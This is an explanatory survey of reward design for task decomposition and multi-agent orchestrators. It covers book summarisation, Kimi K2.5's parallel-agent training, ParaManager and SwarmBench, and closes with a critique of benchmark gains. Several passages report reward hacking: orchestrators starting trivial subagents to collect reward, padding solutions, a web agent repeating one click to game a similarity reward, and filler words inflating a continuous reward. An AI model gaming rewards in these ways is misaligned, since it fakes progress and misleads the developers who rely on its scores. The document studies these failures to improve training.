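MONA needs an overseer who can judge each action, but some tasks are too large for that. For example, nobody can tell whether a summary of a novel is accurate without knowing the novel. A common remedy is to divide the task until each part is small enough to do and to judge. A developer can then supervise the division, the work on the parts, or both. In early systems, people designed the division and judged the work on the parts. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026, learned to divide tasks itself, while the models that worked on the parts stayed fixed.

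### Book summaries judged piece by piece

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of ways to align AI systems on tasks whose results are hard or slow for people to evaluate.

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a fixed program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the whole book. The team aimed to shorten the text five- to tenfold at each level. With tenfold shortening, a 100,000-word novel becomes 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

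Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning. Each piece of the task was a separate training episode, and its reward didn't affect any other piece. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries. This saved labellers a great deal of reading. The team estimates that collecting data on whole-book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

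To test the model, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in its training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like a list of events.

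Training on only the opening part of each book, usually 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them, worked about as well as training on every level of the hierarchy. The team's last model trained on the full hierarchy was noticeably worse than the one before it.

### Errors between the pieces

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries of their parts at any level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. For example, if each level has a 90% chance of keeping an important event, the event has only a 73% chance of remaining after three levels.

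Some errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same passage could easily accept this. At the next level, labellers judge the new summary against the lower-level one, so repeating the proposal would count as accurate, and the book summary could be wrong even though every piece passed its own check.

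Other information is spread too thinly for any one piece of the text to contain it. Growing resentment between two characters may show in dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. A clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to divide the text better than their fixed program did, but they doubt this would solve every such case.

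The hierarchy does make mistakes easier to find. A reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the passage it came from.

### Ought's case for supervising the process

In 2021, it was an open question how many natural tasks can be divided in this way. Wu and colleagues cite Ought, a research non-profit that was studying the question. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argue for division. They contrast systems trained end to end on their final results with systems built from steps that people understand and supervise. They think the second kind can help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late or can't be measured, such as long-range policy decisions, and has less opportunity to game a measure of success. They also warn that developers who come to depend on end-to-end training would find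 it hard to switch back.

A chain of steps simple enough for people to follow may perform worse than a system free to choose its own method. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) tested whether carefully improving the steps could make up the difference. They wrote programs that split a question about a scientific paper into several calls to a language model. A developer then inspected the record of each call, found the failing component, and improved it by dividing it further or giving it more context.

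Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing. The baselines were programs that divided the task less, so the gains combine the benefit of dividing the task with the benefit of a person repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The workflow depends on that person's work, which Moonshot replaced with reinforcement learning.

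### Why Moonshot trains only the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5 can work alone or as what Moonshot calls an Agent Swarm. In a swarm, an orchestrator divides the task among subagents, which are other instances of the model that work in parallel. The orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a written role and another that assigns it a task. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back a single message. In one of Moonshot's examples, a user supplies 32 recordings of a video game, about 40 gigabytes in total, and asks for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator creates a subagent for each recording and builds the page from their reports.

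The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained the orchestrator with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the subagents' outputs as outside information, like web search results.

Moonshot gives two reasons for this. The first is that a single reward for the final result can't show which agents deserve it, since some subagents may work well even when the answer is wrong, or badly when it is right. An outcome reward has the same problem with the steps of a single trace. The second is stability. An orchestrator that trains alongside its subagents has to learn to use workers whose abilities keep changing. If the subagents are frozen, a way of dividing the task that works before an update will work about as well after it.

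Freezing the subagents also saves computation, because the team could start with small ones and switch to larger ones later. But reinforcement learning on these tasks can't make frozen subagents better at their parts.

### Three rewards for an orchestrator

The reward for an attempt y at a task x has three terms:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

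The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and the second rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish. Both are process rewards, though they depend on how the work was organised rather than on what the orchestrator wrote in its trace. The last term, r_perf, is the outcome reward for the quality of the final result.

Each process reward counters a particular failure. Without r_parallel, training can end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. With r_parallel alone, the orchestrator can raise its reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and r_finish is meant to prevent it.

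Suppose a user wants a table of the founding year and current director of 40 museums. Working alone, the model reaches its step limit about halfway through. Moonshot describes its two process rewards in words, so the table below uses simple versions. The parallel reward is 1 if the orchestrator starts at least four subagents, and the finish reward is the share of subagents that complete their subtasks. Both rewards start with a weight of 0.3. The result is the share of the museum table that is correct.

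| What the orchestrator does | Parallel | Finish | Result | Total early in training | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Divides the museums clumsily; half the subagents finish | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| Divides them evenly among four subagents | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.9 |
| Starts 20 subagents that give up at once, then works alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
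| Starts 20 subagents with trivial tasks, then works alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.5 |

The first two rows show how serial collapse happens. Early in training, an orchestrator divides tasks badly, so if only results are rewarded, it scores higher by working alone. Training would then reinforce working alone before the orchestrator had learned to divide tasks well. The parallel reward raises the score for the clumsy division, but it also raises the score for the useless subagents in the fourth row. Without the finish reward, the useless subagents would score 0.80 and the clumsy division 0.70. Adding the finish reward puts the clumsy division ahead.

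But the finish reward doesn't measure whether a finished subtask was worth doing. Asking 20 subagents for today's date earns 1.10, more than an honest but clumsy attempt. Step scores have the same weakness, since a policy can collect more of them by padding a solution.

Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training. In the last column, only the result counts, and neither kind of sham scores higher than working alone. But the clumsy division also scores lower than working alone again, so the orchestrator has to learn to divide tasks well while the process rewards still make up for its poor early attempts.

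Gradually reducing the bonus for starting subagents works for K2.5 because its training leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. With that division, even a tiny bonus could keep much of its influence in groups with equally good results, as R1's language reward can. This could continue until the bonus's weight reached exactly zero.

### Counting time by critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt may take, and counts time in a way that favours useful parallel work. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of subagents. The stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

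$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

S_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, and S_sub,i is the number subagent i takes. If each museum needs five searches and the final answer takes one more step, different plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 201 | 201 |
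| Four subagents, ten museums each | 202 | 52 |
| Four subagents, one with 31 museums and the others with three | 202 | 157 |
| Four subagents that each research all 40 museums | 802 | 202 |
| Twenty trivial subtasks, then one agent does everything | 222 | 203 |

The even division takes about a quarter of the time with almost the same amount of work. The uneven one starts as many subagents but saves far less time, because the task can't finish until the subagent with 31 museums does. Trivial subtasks and duplicated work save no time.

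With a limit of 100 critical steps, a single agent would finish only 19 museums, while the even division would finish all 40 with time to spare. Because the limit affects how much gets finished, the outcome reward favours useful parallel work even after the two process rewards are gone. Moonshot chose training tasks that also favour parallel work. They require searching many sources, following several lines of reasoning or working through large sets of files, and are hard to finish one step at a time within the limit. The prompts don't tell the model to work in parallel.

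Critical steps measure waiting time, not the total amount of work. If three subagents instead of one researched each group of ten museums, the attempt would still take 52 critical steps, but the total number of steps would rise from 202 to 602. The repeated research might catch some mistakes, or it might be wasted. The formula also counts a quick search and a slow download as one step each.

### The swarm against a single agent

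During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. *Kimi K2.5* compares the finished swarm with the same model working alone on three benchmarks. In BrowseComp, the model must find facts that are hard to find on the web. In WideSearch, it must compile large tables of information, and the score combines how complete and accurate the entries are. Moonshot built the third benchmark from tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or downloading many files.

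| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| BrowseComp, single agent allowed to clear its context | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp comes mostly from handling long contexts better. In the first row, an attempt that outgrew the model's context window counted as a failure. In the second, the single agent discarded its history when the window filled up, and this crude method recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points. A swarm avoids the problem because each subagent keeps its own search history and returns only its findings. Moonshot reports that the swarm also needed far fewer critical steps than the agent that cleared its context. The remaining 3.5-point lead was measured in only one run of the benchmark.

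The swarm could also do much more work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls. The scores don't show how a single agent would do with the same total effort, for example by making several attempts and choosing the most common answer. Apart from BrowseComp, the largest gain was on Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks the company designed to reward parallel work.

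The evidence on speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with a larger advantage at higher target scores. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time roughly quadrupled, to more than seven units on Moonshot's scale, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. On Kimi's website, Moonshot reports the same range as a reduction in critical steps, and says this reduces real time by a factor of up to 4.5. How closely the reduction in steps matches the reduction in real time depends on how long each step takes and whether there is enough hardware to run all the subagents at once.

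Zhang (2026) surveys this field in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Zhang also warns that Moonshot's figures of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps haven't been independently verified. (Moonshot claims 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6.) The benchmark results compare a finished swarm with a single agent, so they can't show how much the parallel reward, the finish reward or the time limit contributed.

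### ParaManager: four rewards at fixed weights

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained a much smaller orchestrator called ParaManager, which has 4 billion parameters. It directs models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, along with a code interpreter and a search tool. It works in up to 12 rounds and can make up to four calls at once in each round. As in PARL, training applies only to the text that the orchestrator writes.

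The team first fine-tuned it on 4,470 successful attempts at mathematics problems. When several attempts at a problem had succeeded, they preferred one in which a call had failed and the orchestrator had recovered. They then used GRPO on another 3,742 problems, with a reward that adds four parts:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{diversity}}+R_{\text{efficiency}}$$

- Task: 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
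- Format: the share of rounds in which the orchestrator's output follows the required layout.
- Diversity: half a point if the average number of calls per round reaches a threshold, and half a point if the number of different tools reaches another.
- Efficiency: the average of two scores, one for the length of the attempt and one for the cost of its calls. Each is 1 within a target budget and falls steadily to 0 at twice the budget.

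The diversity reward serves the same purpose as Moonshot's parallel reward, but it stops growing at the threshold, so 20 trivial calls earn no more than the minimum number needed to reach it. The cost score then penalises the extra calls. Moonshot's critical steps would exclude most of them, since the calls run in parallel. But ParaManager's reward has no counterpart to r_finish. As Yuan and colleagues define it, the diversity reward counts the calls that the orchestrator makes, whether or not they succeed.

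The four parts carry equal weight, so a good answer can score the same as a bad one. Suppose four attempts at a problem all follow the format, and any attempt that uses only one tool misses both diversity thresholds. The last column gives each attempt's GRPO advantage.

| Attempt | Task | Format | Diversity | Efficiency | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, several tools in parallel, within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | +1.73 |
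| Right, one tool, within budget | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −0.58 |
| Right, several tools in parallel, twice the budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, several tools in parallel, within budget | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.58 |

Training discourages the simple correct solution as strongly as the wrong answer. That may be acceptable while an orchestrator is learning to use its tools, but a problem that needs only one call still needs only one later in training. Reducing the weights during training, as Moonshot does, would remove the penalty. Giving right and wrong answers their own narrow reward ranges, as HERO does, would keep the two from receiving the same reward.

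Yuan and colleagues report that ParaManager outperformed fixed workflows and other trained orchestrators on benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, although it was trained only on mathematics problems. It also worked with larger models that it hadn't directed during training. Reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, so the policy had less time to exploit ties like these than it would have had in a long run.

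### More subagents, but not always more benefit

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten existing models direct a swarm of subagents. Its 400 problems are of eight kinds, including finding the cause of a system failure, downloading files and writing long surveys. To isolate organising skill, the team didn't let the orchestrator use tools or solve anything itself, and hid part of the task's material from it. Every orchestrator chose its subagents from the same pool of models.

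The team measured the parallelism rate, which is the average number of subagents running at the same time, and the parallelism gain, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved at least as large a gain with a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain with only a moderate rate. The team attributes the difference to how well the orchestrator organised the work, since waiting and repetition can use up the time that extra subagents save.

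Even a large gain doesn't prove that the extra work was useful. If four subagents each research all 40 museums in parallel, they finish in a quarter of the time they would take in sequence, but the user waits as long as for a single agent. The gain has to be considered alongside accuracy, where K2.5 did less well. It averaged 32.8% over the eight tasks, compared with 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three other open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1 and the largest Qwen model tested, scored about 40%. K2.5's best results were in diagnosing failures and in a treasure hunt, where only GPT-5.4 did better.

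SwarmBench tests Moonshot's training only indirectly. During training, K2.5 directed copies of itself and could also do some of the work, while in SwarmBench it directed other companies' models and could do none. Its low score may be partly because what it learned doesn't transfer to different subagents. Still, the result fits the worry that rewarding a model for starting subagents can leave it with a preference for starting them.

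Spending more didn't reliably help either. Accuracy generally rose with cost in mathematics and file downloads, but in most of the other tasks some of the cheaper runs were already close to the best. Gao, Jin and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining received the lowest grades overall. Neither of Moonshot's process rewards covers this skill, since both can reach their maximum before the orchestrator has read any reports, so it can learn the skill only from the reward for the final result. The book summaries were also weak at combining, often listing events without connecting them.

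### When a good division meets a failed part

If the orchestrator divides the 40 museums sensibly but one subagent copies a director's name from an outdated page, the table will be wrong. PARL then penalizes only the orchestrator, because the orchestrator is the only part of the system being trained.

This unfairness partly averages out over many attempts. Suppose a task counts as solved only if all four parts are right, and each subagent gets its part right 90% of the time. The good division then succeeds in 66% of attempts. If working alone succeeds in 50%, then when only one of the two succeeds, it is the good division about two-thirds of the time. Training therefore still favors the good division, though it needs more samples than it would if the subagents never failed.

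The orchestrator also learns from these failures which divisions its subagents can carry out. With 20 parts instead of four, the chance that every subagent succeeds drops to 12%, so the orchestrator would learn to use fewer, larger parts. But this lesson applies only to these subagents. If each succeeded 99% of the time, all 20 would succeed in 82% of attempts. An orchestrator trained with weak subagents could keep dividing tasks into too few parts when it gets stronger ones. Moonshot switches from small to large subagents during training, which gives the orchestrator a chance to adjust.

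An orchestrator can also repair a failure instead of being penalized for it. ParaManager receives a status with every result, showing whether the call worked, timed out or had an error, and the team chose demonstrations that taught it to retry. If a second attempt at a failed part also succeeds 90% of the time, each part succeeds in 99% of cases and all four do in 96%. Retrying helps only when the orchestrator can detect the failure. The subagent with the outdated page would report success, and r_finish would presumably count its subtask as finished.

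The book summaries had the opposite problem. Wu and colleagues judged each piece separately, so a bad summary of one chapter never lowered the reward for another. But when the model wrote "her hand in marriage", the error came mainly from how the text was divided, which had separated the passage from the rest of the chapter, and the program that divided the text never received a reward signal.

To locate the fault more precisely, a developer could keep the division, rerun the failed part several times, and see how often the final result becomes correct. If it usually does, the subagent was at fault, but if it rarely does, the division or the instructions probably were. This is the same idea as sampling continuations to score a reasoning step, and it also takes a lot of compute because every test repeats part of a long task.

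Zhang found little work of this kind. Of the 84 works in the survey, 23 assign credit or training signals to whole agents and eight to the orchestrator. Only two do so for individual messages between agents, and only one of those explicitly estimates what would have happened with a different message. Zhang also found no method that trains an orchestrator specifically to decide when to stop. That decision matters when part of the task has failed, because the orchestrator must either try again or answer with what it has.

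## Whether the reported gains survive comparison

The teams that proposed the methods in earlier sections reported most of the gains themselves, and each team chose its own model, data, baseline and tests. PAPO gained five points on one benchmark and PROF gained an average of two or three points across five benchmarks, but these results don't show which method is better. A few studies train one model with several reward designs under the same settings, which makes their comparisons fairer, though the experiments are small.

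### Four rewards on one model

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's school word problems with four different rewards. The hard reward gave 1 point for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for format. The continuous reward combined four scores: how close the answer was to the right number, how predictable the text was, whether the reasoning agreed with the answer, and surface features such as length and mathematical symbols. Two hybrid rewards shifted from one design to the other between steps 50 and 150 of a 200-step run.

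| Reward | Test accuracy | Average reward | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40% | 0.287 | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.589 | 0.911 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% | 0.588 | 0.755 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% | 0.589 | 0.904 |

The hard reward gave the best accuracy. Under the continuous reward, the model quickly raised its scores on the easy components, such as predictability, but its accuracy barely improved. Sahoo notes that a model can also raise such a reward by inserting words like "first" and "second" without any real logic.

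According to the paper's abstract, training is more stable with the hybrids than with either pure design, but the paper's results contradict this. The continuous reward has the highest stability score and one of the hybrids has the lowest. The score only measures how little the reward varied, so a reward that gave every response the same mark would get a perfect stability score even though the model could learn nothing from it.

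Sahoo tested each model on 100 problems after a single training run. If the results are treated as independent, the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards is about 1.8 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation), and the 7-point gap to the hybrids is about one. This is weak evidence for the ranking. It is also weak evidence about PRMs, because the continuous reward never checked whether a step was valid.

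### One PRM used in several ways

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) compares several ways of using the same PRM. Its own method, PROGRS, adds a weighted PRM score to each response's outcome advantage. If the answer is wrong, PROGRS first subtracts the average PRM score of the group's wrong answers from that response's PRM score.

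In one example, the model had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The solution read well, and the PRM scored it 0.736. The group's wrong answers averaged 0.643, so PROGRS counted only the difference, 0.093. PROGRS also lowers the score of a response whose step scores fluctuate sharply.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems. The averages below are calculated from the paper's scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

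| Training | Responses per problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 8 | 30.7% |
| Answer check only | 16 | 31.5% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 34.4% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 35.6% |
| PROGRS without centring | 8 | 32.2% |
| PRM scores centred over the whole group | 4 | 29.2% |
| A reward for each step | 4 | 27.8% |
| Filtering responses by PRM score | 4 | 27.1% |
| PRM scores converted to rankings | 4 | 24.0% |

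With the same PRM and the same number of responses, the choice of method changed average accuracy by ten points. But the team didn't train an answer-only model with four responses, so the results can't show whether the four alternatives were harmful or just had too few responses to learn from. Centring over the whole group did better than PROGRS on AIME 2024, 13.3% to 10.7%, and slightly better on AMC23, although the paper states that PROGRS came first on all six benchmarks in this comparison.

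Part of PROGRS's gain may not come from the PRM's judgement. Right answers keep their full PRM score, so PROGRS gives them extra reward and reinforces every answer in a group even when all of them are right. Centring over the whole group removes most of this effect. A useful control would give every right answer a fixed bonus without using a PRM.

PROGRS's overall lead disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 42.1% with eight responses and the stronger answer-only run averaged 42.6%. PROGRS was ahead on the three larger benchmarks, including by 4.2 points on MATH-500, but behind on the three small contest sets. Since results on the larger sets are less noisy, PROGRS may still have helped, but by less than it did with the smaller model.

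### One merging rule for two kinds of signal

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, test whether one way of merging signals works for different process signals. Their method, PASS, makes three changes to GRPO:

- It standardises the process, outcome and format rewards separately within each group, much as PAPO does with two signals.
- It gives shared credit to neighbouring steps that have similar scores.
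- It divides the accumulated process credit by length.

PRM scores are usually positive, which can reward padding, and the last change guards against this. Teacher scores from on-policy distillation can instead reward stopping early. On the student's own text, log π_T − log π is zero or negative on average, so a longer response tends to accumulate a larger penalty.

Wang and colleagues tried PASS with a PRM on mathematics, and with teacher scores on questions that require combining several facts. They report that first-attempt accuracy improved over the matching GRPO baseline in every setting, including under two ways of standardising rewards. This is some evidence that the rule works with more than one kind of signal. It doesn't show which signal is better, because the task changed along with the signal.

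### A web agent that learned one click

Zhuang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *WorkForceAgent-R1* that more detailed rewards made training worse. They trained models to carry out office tasks on web pages, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. They split each task into single actions and compared the model's choice with the action in a scripted solution. An exact match earned 1, and the right type of action with the wrong details earned 0.1. The model could also earn 0.1 for correct formatting and lose 0.9 for writing anything after the action.

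The team compared this sparse reward with two denser ones. The first rewarded text similarity between the model's action and the correct one. Average reward rose quickly to almost 0.6 and then fluctuated, while responses shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat click('a324'), the most common action in its prompts, whatever the task was.

This was rewarded because a wrong action can closely resemble the correct one as text. If the correct action is click('b17'), then click('a324') presses the wrong button, but the two share nine characters. One common similarity measure gives the pair 0.72, while the sparse reward would give only 0.1 for the action type.

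The second dense reward required an exact match for the action type and used similarity only for the details. The model trained with this reward learned to keep writing actions after it should have stopped. The sparse reward gave more stable training and better results, which Zhuang and colleagues show as curves.

Partial credit for resembling the right action failed, but the experiment doesn't show that rewarding only the finished task works best, because even the sparse reward scored each action separately. None of the rewards judged the model's reasoning, and a grader that could interpret the page would have rated the wrong button as useless.

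### One problem out of 30

Many of the comparisons rely on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. If two equally good models each have a 20% chance of solving any problem, and each is tested once, their scores will differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 points, about 63% of the time. In practice the noise is somewhat smaller, because a model solves some problems almost every time and others almost never.

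PROGRS's reported gain on AIME 2024 amounts to one problem. It averaged 12.0% with eight responses per problem, while both answer-only runs averaged 8.7%. On AIME 2025, the answer-only run with eight responses scored 12.3%, ahead of both PROGRS runs. The answer-only run with 16 responses scored only 8.0%, although more responses should normally help.

These figures are averages over ten runs, more than most papers in this area report. The standard deviations on AIME 2024 were between 1.6 and 4.0 points. However, the paper calls them independent runs in one place and evaluation runs in another. If they were ten tests of the same trained model, the spread doesn't include the variation between training runs. Averaging more attempts also doesn't help if the 30 problems on AIME 2024 happen to suit one model.

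In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on mathematics benchmarks depend heavily on random seeds, prompt format, sampling settings and hardware. When they retested recent models under standard conditions, reinforcement learning brought modest improvements, far smaller than the original papers had claimed. Those gains often failed to carry over to other tests, especially when the original evidence came from small sets such as AIME 2024. Supervised fine-tuning generalised more consistently. The retests covered reinforcement learning in general, but a gain of a point or two from a process reward is even harder to distinguish from noise.

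### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Most of the process-reward experiments use Qwen models, including those for PURE, PRIME, VeriGate and PROGRS. This is risky because Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a Qwen model can improve substantially even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with progressively worse rewards. The model started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards, which gave each response a 1 with 50% probability, raised it by 21.4. Rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1.

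Llama and OLMo models gained little from spurious rewards, or got worse, so Shao and colleagues advise testing new rewards on several model families. A process reward with no useful information could look successful on Qwen if the trained model is compared only with the untrained one.

They trace part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included code. It got 60.9% of those answers right and 28.0% of the others. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this increase would have raised overall accuracy to about 58%. Random rewards raised it to 70.8%, so the extra code explains less than half of the gain.

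To explain how random rewards can change a model, the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen behaviour that was already common. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 5% has an upper limit of 6%. For a token at 90%, the limit is 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping restrains only its downward moves. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and don't draw on information in the reward.

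Another possible cause is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-reward experiment, along with one that rewarded only wrong answers, and got different results on MATH-500 and on RandomCalculation, a benchmark they use as an uncontaminated alternative. They recommend testing on uncontaminated benchmarks and with several model families. The original results also fit this explanation. Random rewards brought a gain of 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, written after the models' training data ended, only rewards for correct answers brought a gain of more than 4.5 points.

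*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised answers inside the model. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model that had learned to solve the question would show the same change, so this test can't distinguish a recalled answer from a real improvement.

Some gains on Qwen may still be real despite these findings. PAPO's gain, for example, disappeared when the grades were random, which suggests that it depended on the real grades. A control like this is more informative than a comparison with the untrained model. Testing on other model families also matters, since one version of PROF lost accuracy on Llama.

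### Baselines that make a method look better

Part of a reported gain can come from measuring the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers against official figures and standardised tests, and found discrepancies. They warn that training may partly teach a model to cope with the test format, which isn't a new reasoning ability. (Prabhu also co-wrote *A Sober Look*, so the two audits aren't fully independent.)

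The *Spurious Rewards* result is also open to this objection. Two other projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report about 64% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with the 49.4% above. With 64% as the baseline, random rewards gained about seven points and correct ones about 14. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the model is very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes give a high starting score. The random rewards still seem to have raised the score, but perhaps much of the gain came from getting the model to answer as well as it already could.

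A method can also do badly because a competing team implemented it. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new reward model with four other kinds, which the team re-implemented using the same data and base models. When the reward models guided a search through possible solutions, the implicit reward model that PRIME builds on did worse than a plain ORM in 23 of 24 comparisons. The shared setup is a strength, but the team trained every model on Math-Shepherd's data, and the implicit model might do better with its original data and settings. The new model did best in most of these comparisons, but its designers had more reason to tune it carefully than the others.

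Choosing the best of several settings also inflates results. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings once each, and the scores vary with a standard deviation of three points, about what PROGRS showed on AIME 2024. The best of the ten will score about 4.6 points above their true average. If the team tries only one setting for the answer-only baseline, the new method will appear almost five points better. A fair comparison would give the baseline the same number of attempts and use separate problems for the final test.

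### Equal steps and unequal cost

Papers often compare methods after the same number of training steps or with the same number of responses. If one method also runs a judge, it uses extra compute that these comparisons leave out. This extra compute is a well-known drawback. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the compute needed for a separate process reward model (PRM) as a reason for deriving step rewards from the policy itself.

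In PROGRS, for example, the PRM has 7 billion parameters and the policy has 1.5 billion. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read or write a token, and six to train on it. The policy therefore needs about 3 billion operations to write each token and 9 billion to train on it. The PRM needs another 14 billion to read the same token, which raises the total per token from 12 billion to 26 billion.

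By this count, PROGRS with four responses uses slightly more compute than answer-only training with eight, although the paper presents it as needing half the budget. It still leads by 3.7 points, but without the claimed saving. The difference in training time may be smaller, since a PRM can process a whole response at once while the policy generates one token at a time. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures don't fully include the PRM, and that training can take substantially more compute than with an answer check alone.

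A judge that writes out an analysis uses more computation than a PRM of the same size that scores a response without generating text. The relative overhead falls when the policy is much larger than the judge. A 7-billion-parameter PRM adds about 117% to the computation for each response from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, but only 25% for a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROF's comparison at equal estimated computation and PRIME's measured training times are therefore more useful than a count of steps.

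### When accuracy ranks the wrong model first

An accuracy score, even a precise and fair one, can't show whether a process signal improved the reasoning. In an August 2026 study, Ren and colleagues found that many correct answers rested on shortcuts. They also calculated how often each model answered correctly without a flagged shortcut.

| Model | Correct | Correct without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
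| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% |

GPT-5.5 gave the most correct answers, but Kimi K3 gave more correct answers with a proper derivation. Gemini's position is less certain because it was one of the three judges and didn't judge its own solutions. Flagging a solution took two votes, so Gemini's solutions were less likely to be flagged because both remaining judges had to agree. All three judges assessed GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them. However, the panel agreed with human experts only 75.4% of the time, so small differences between the models mean little.

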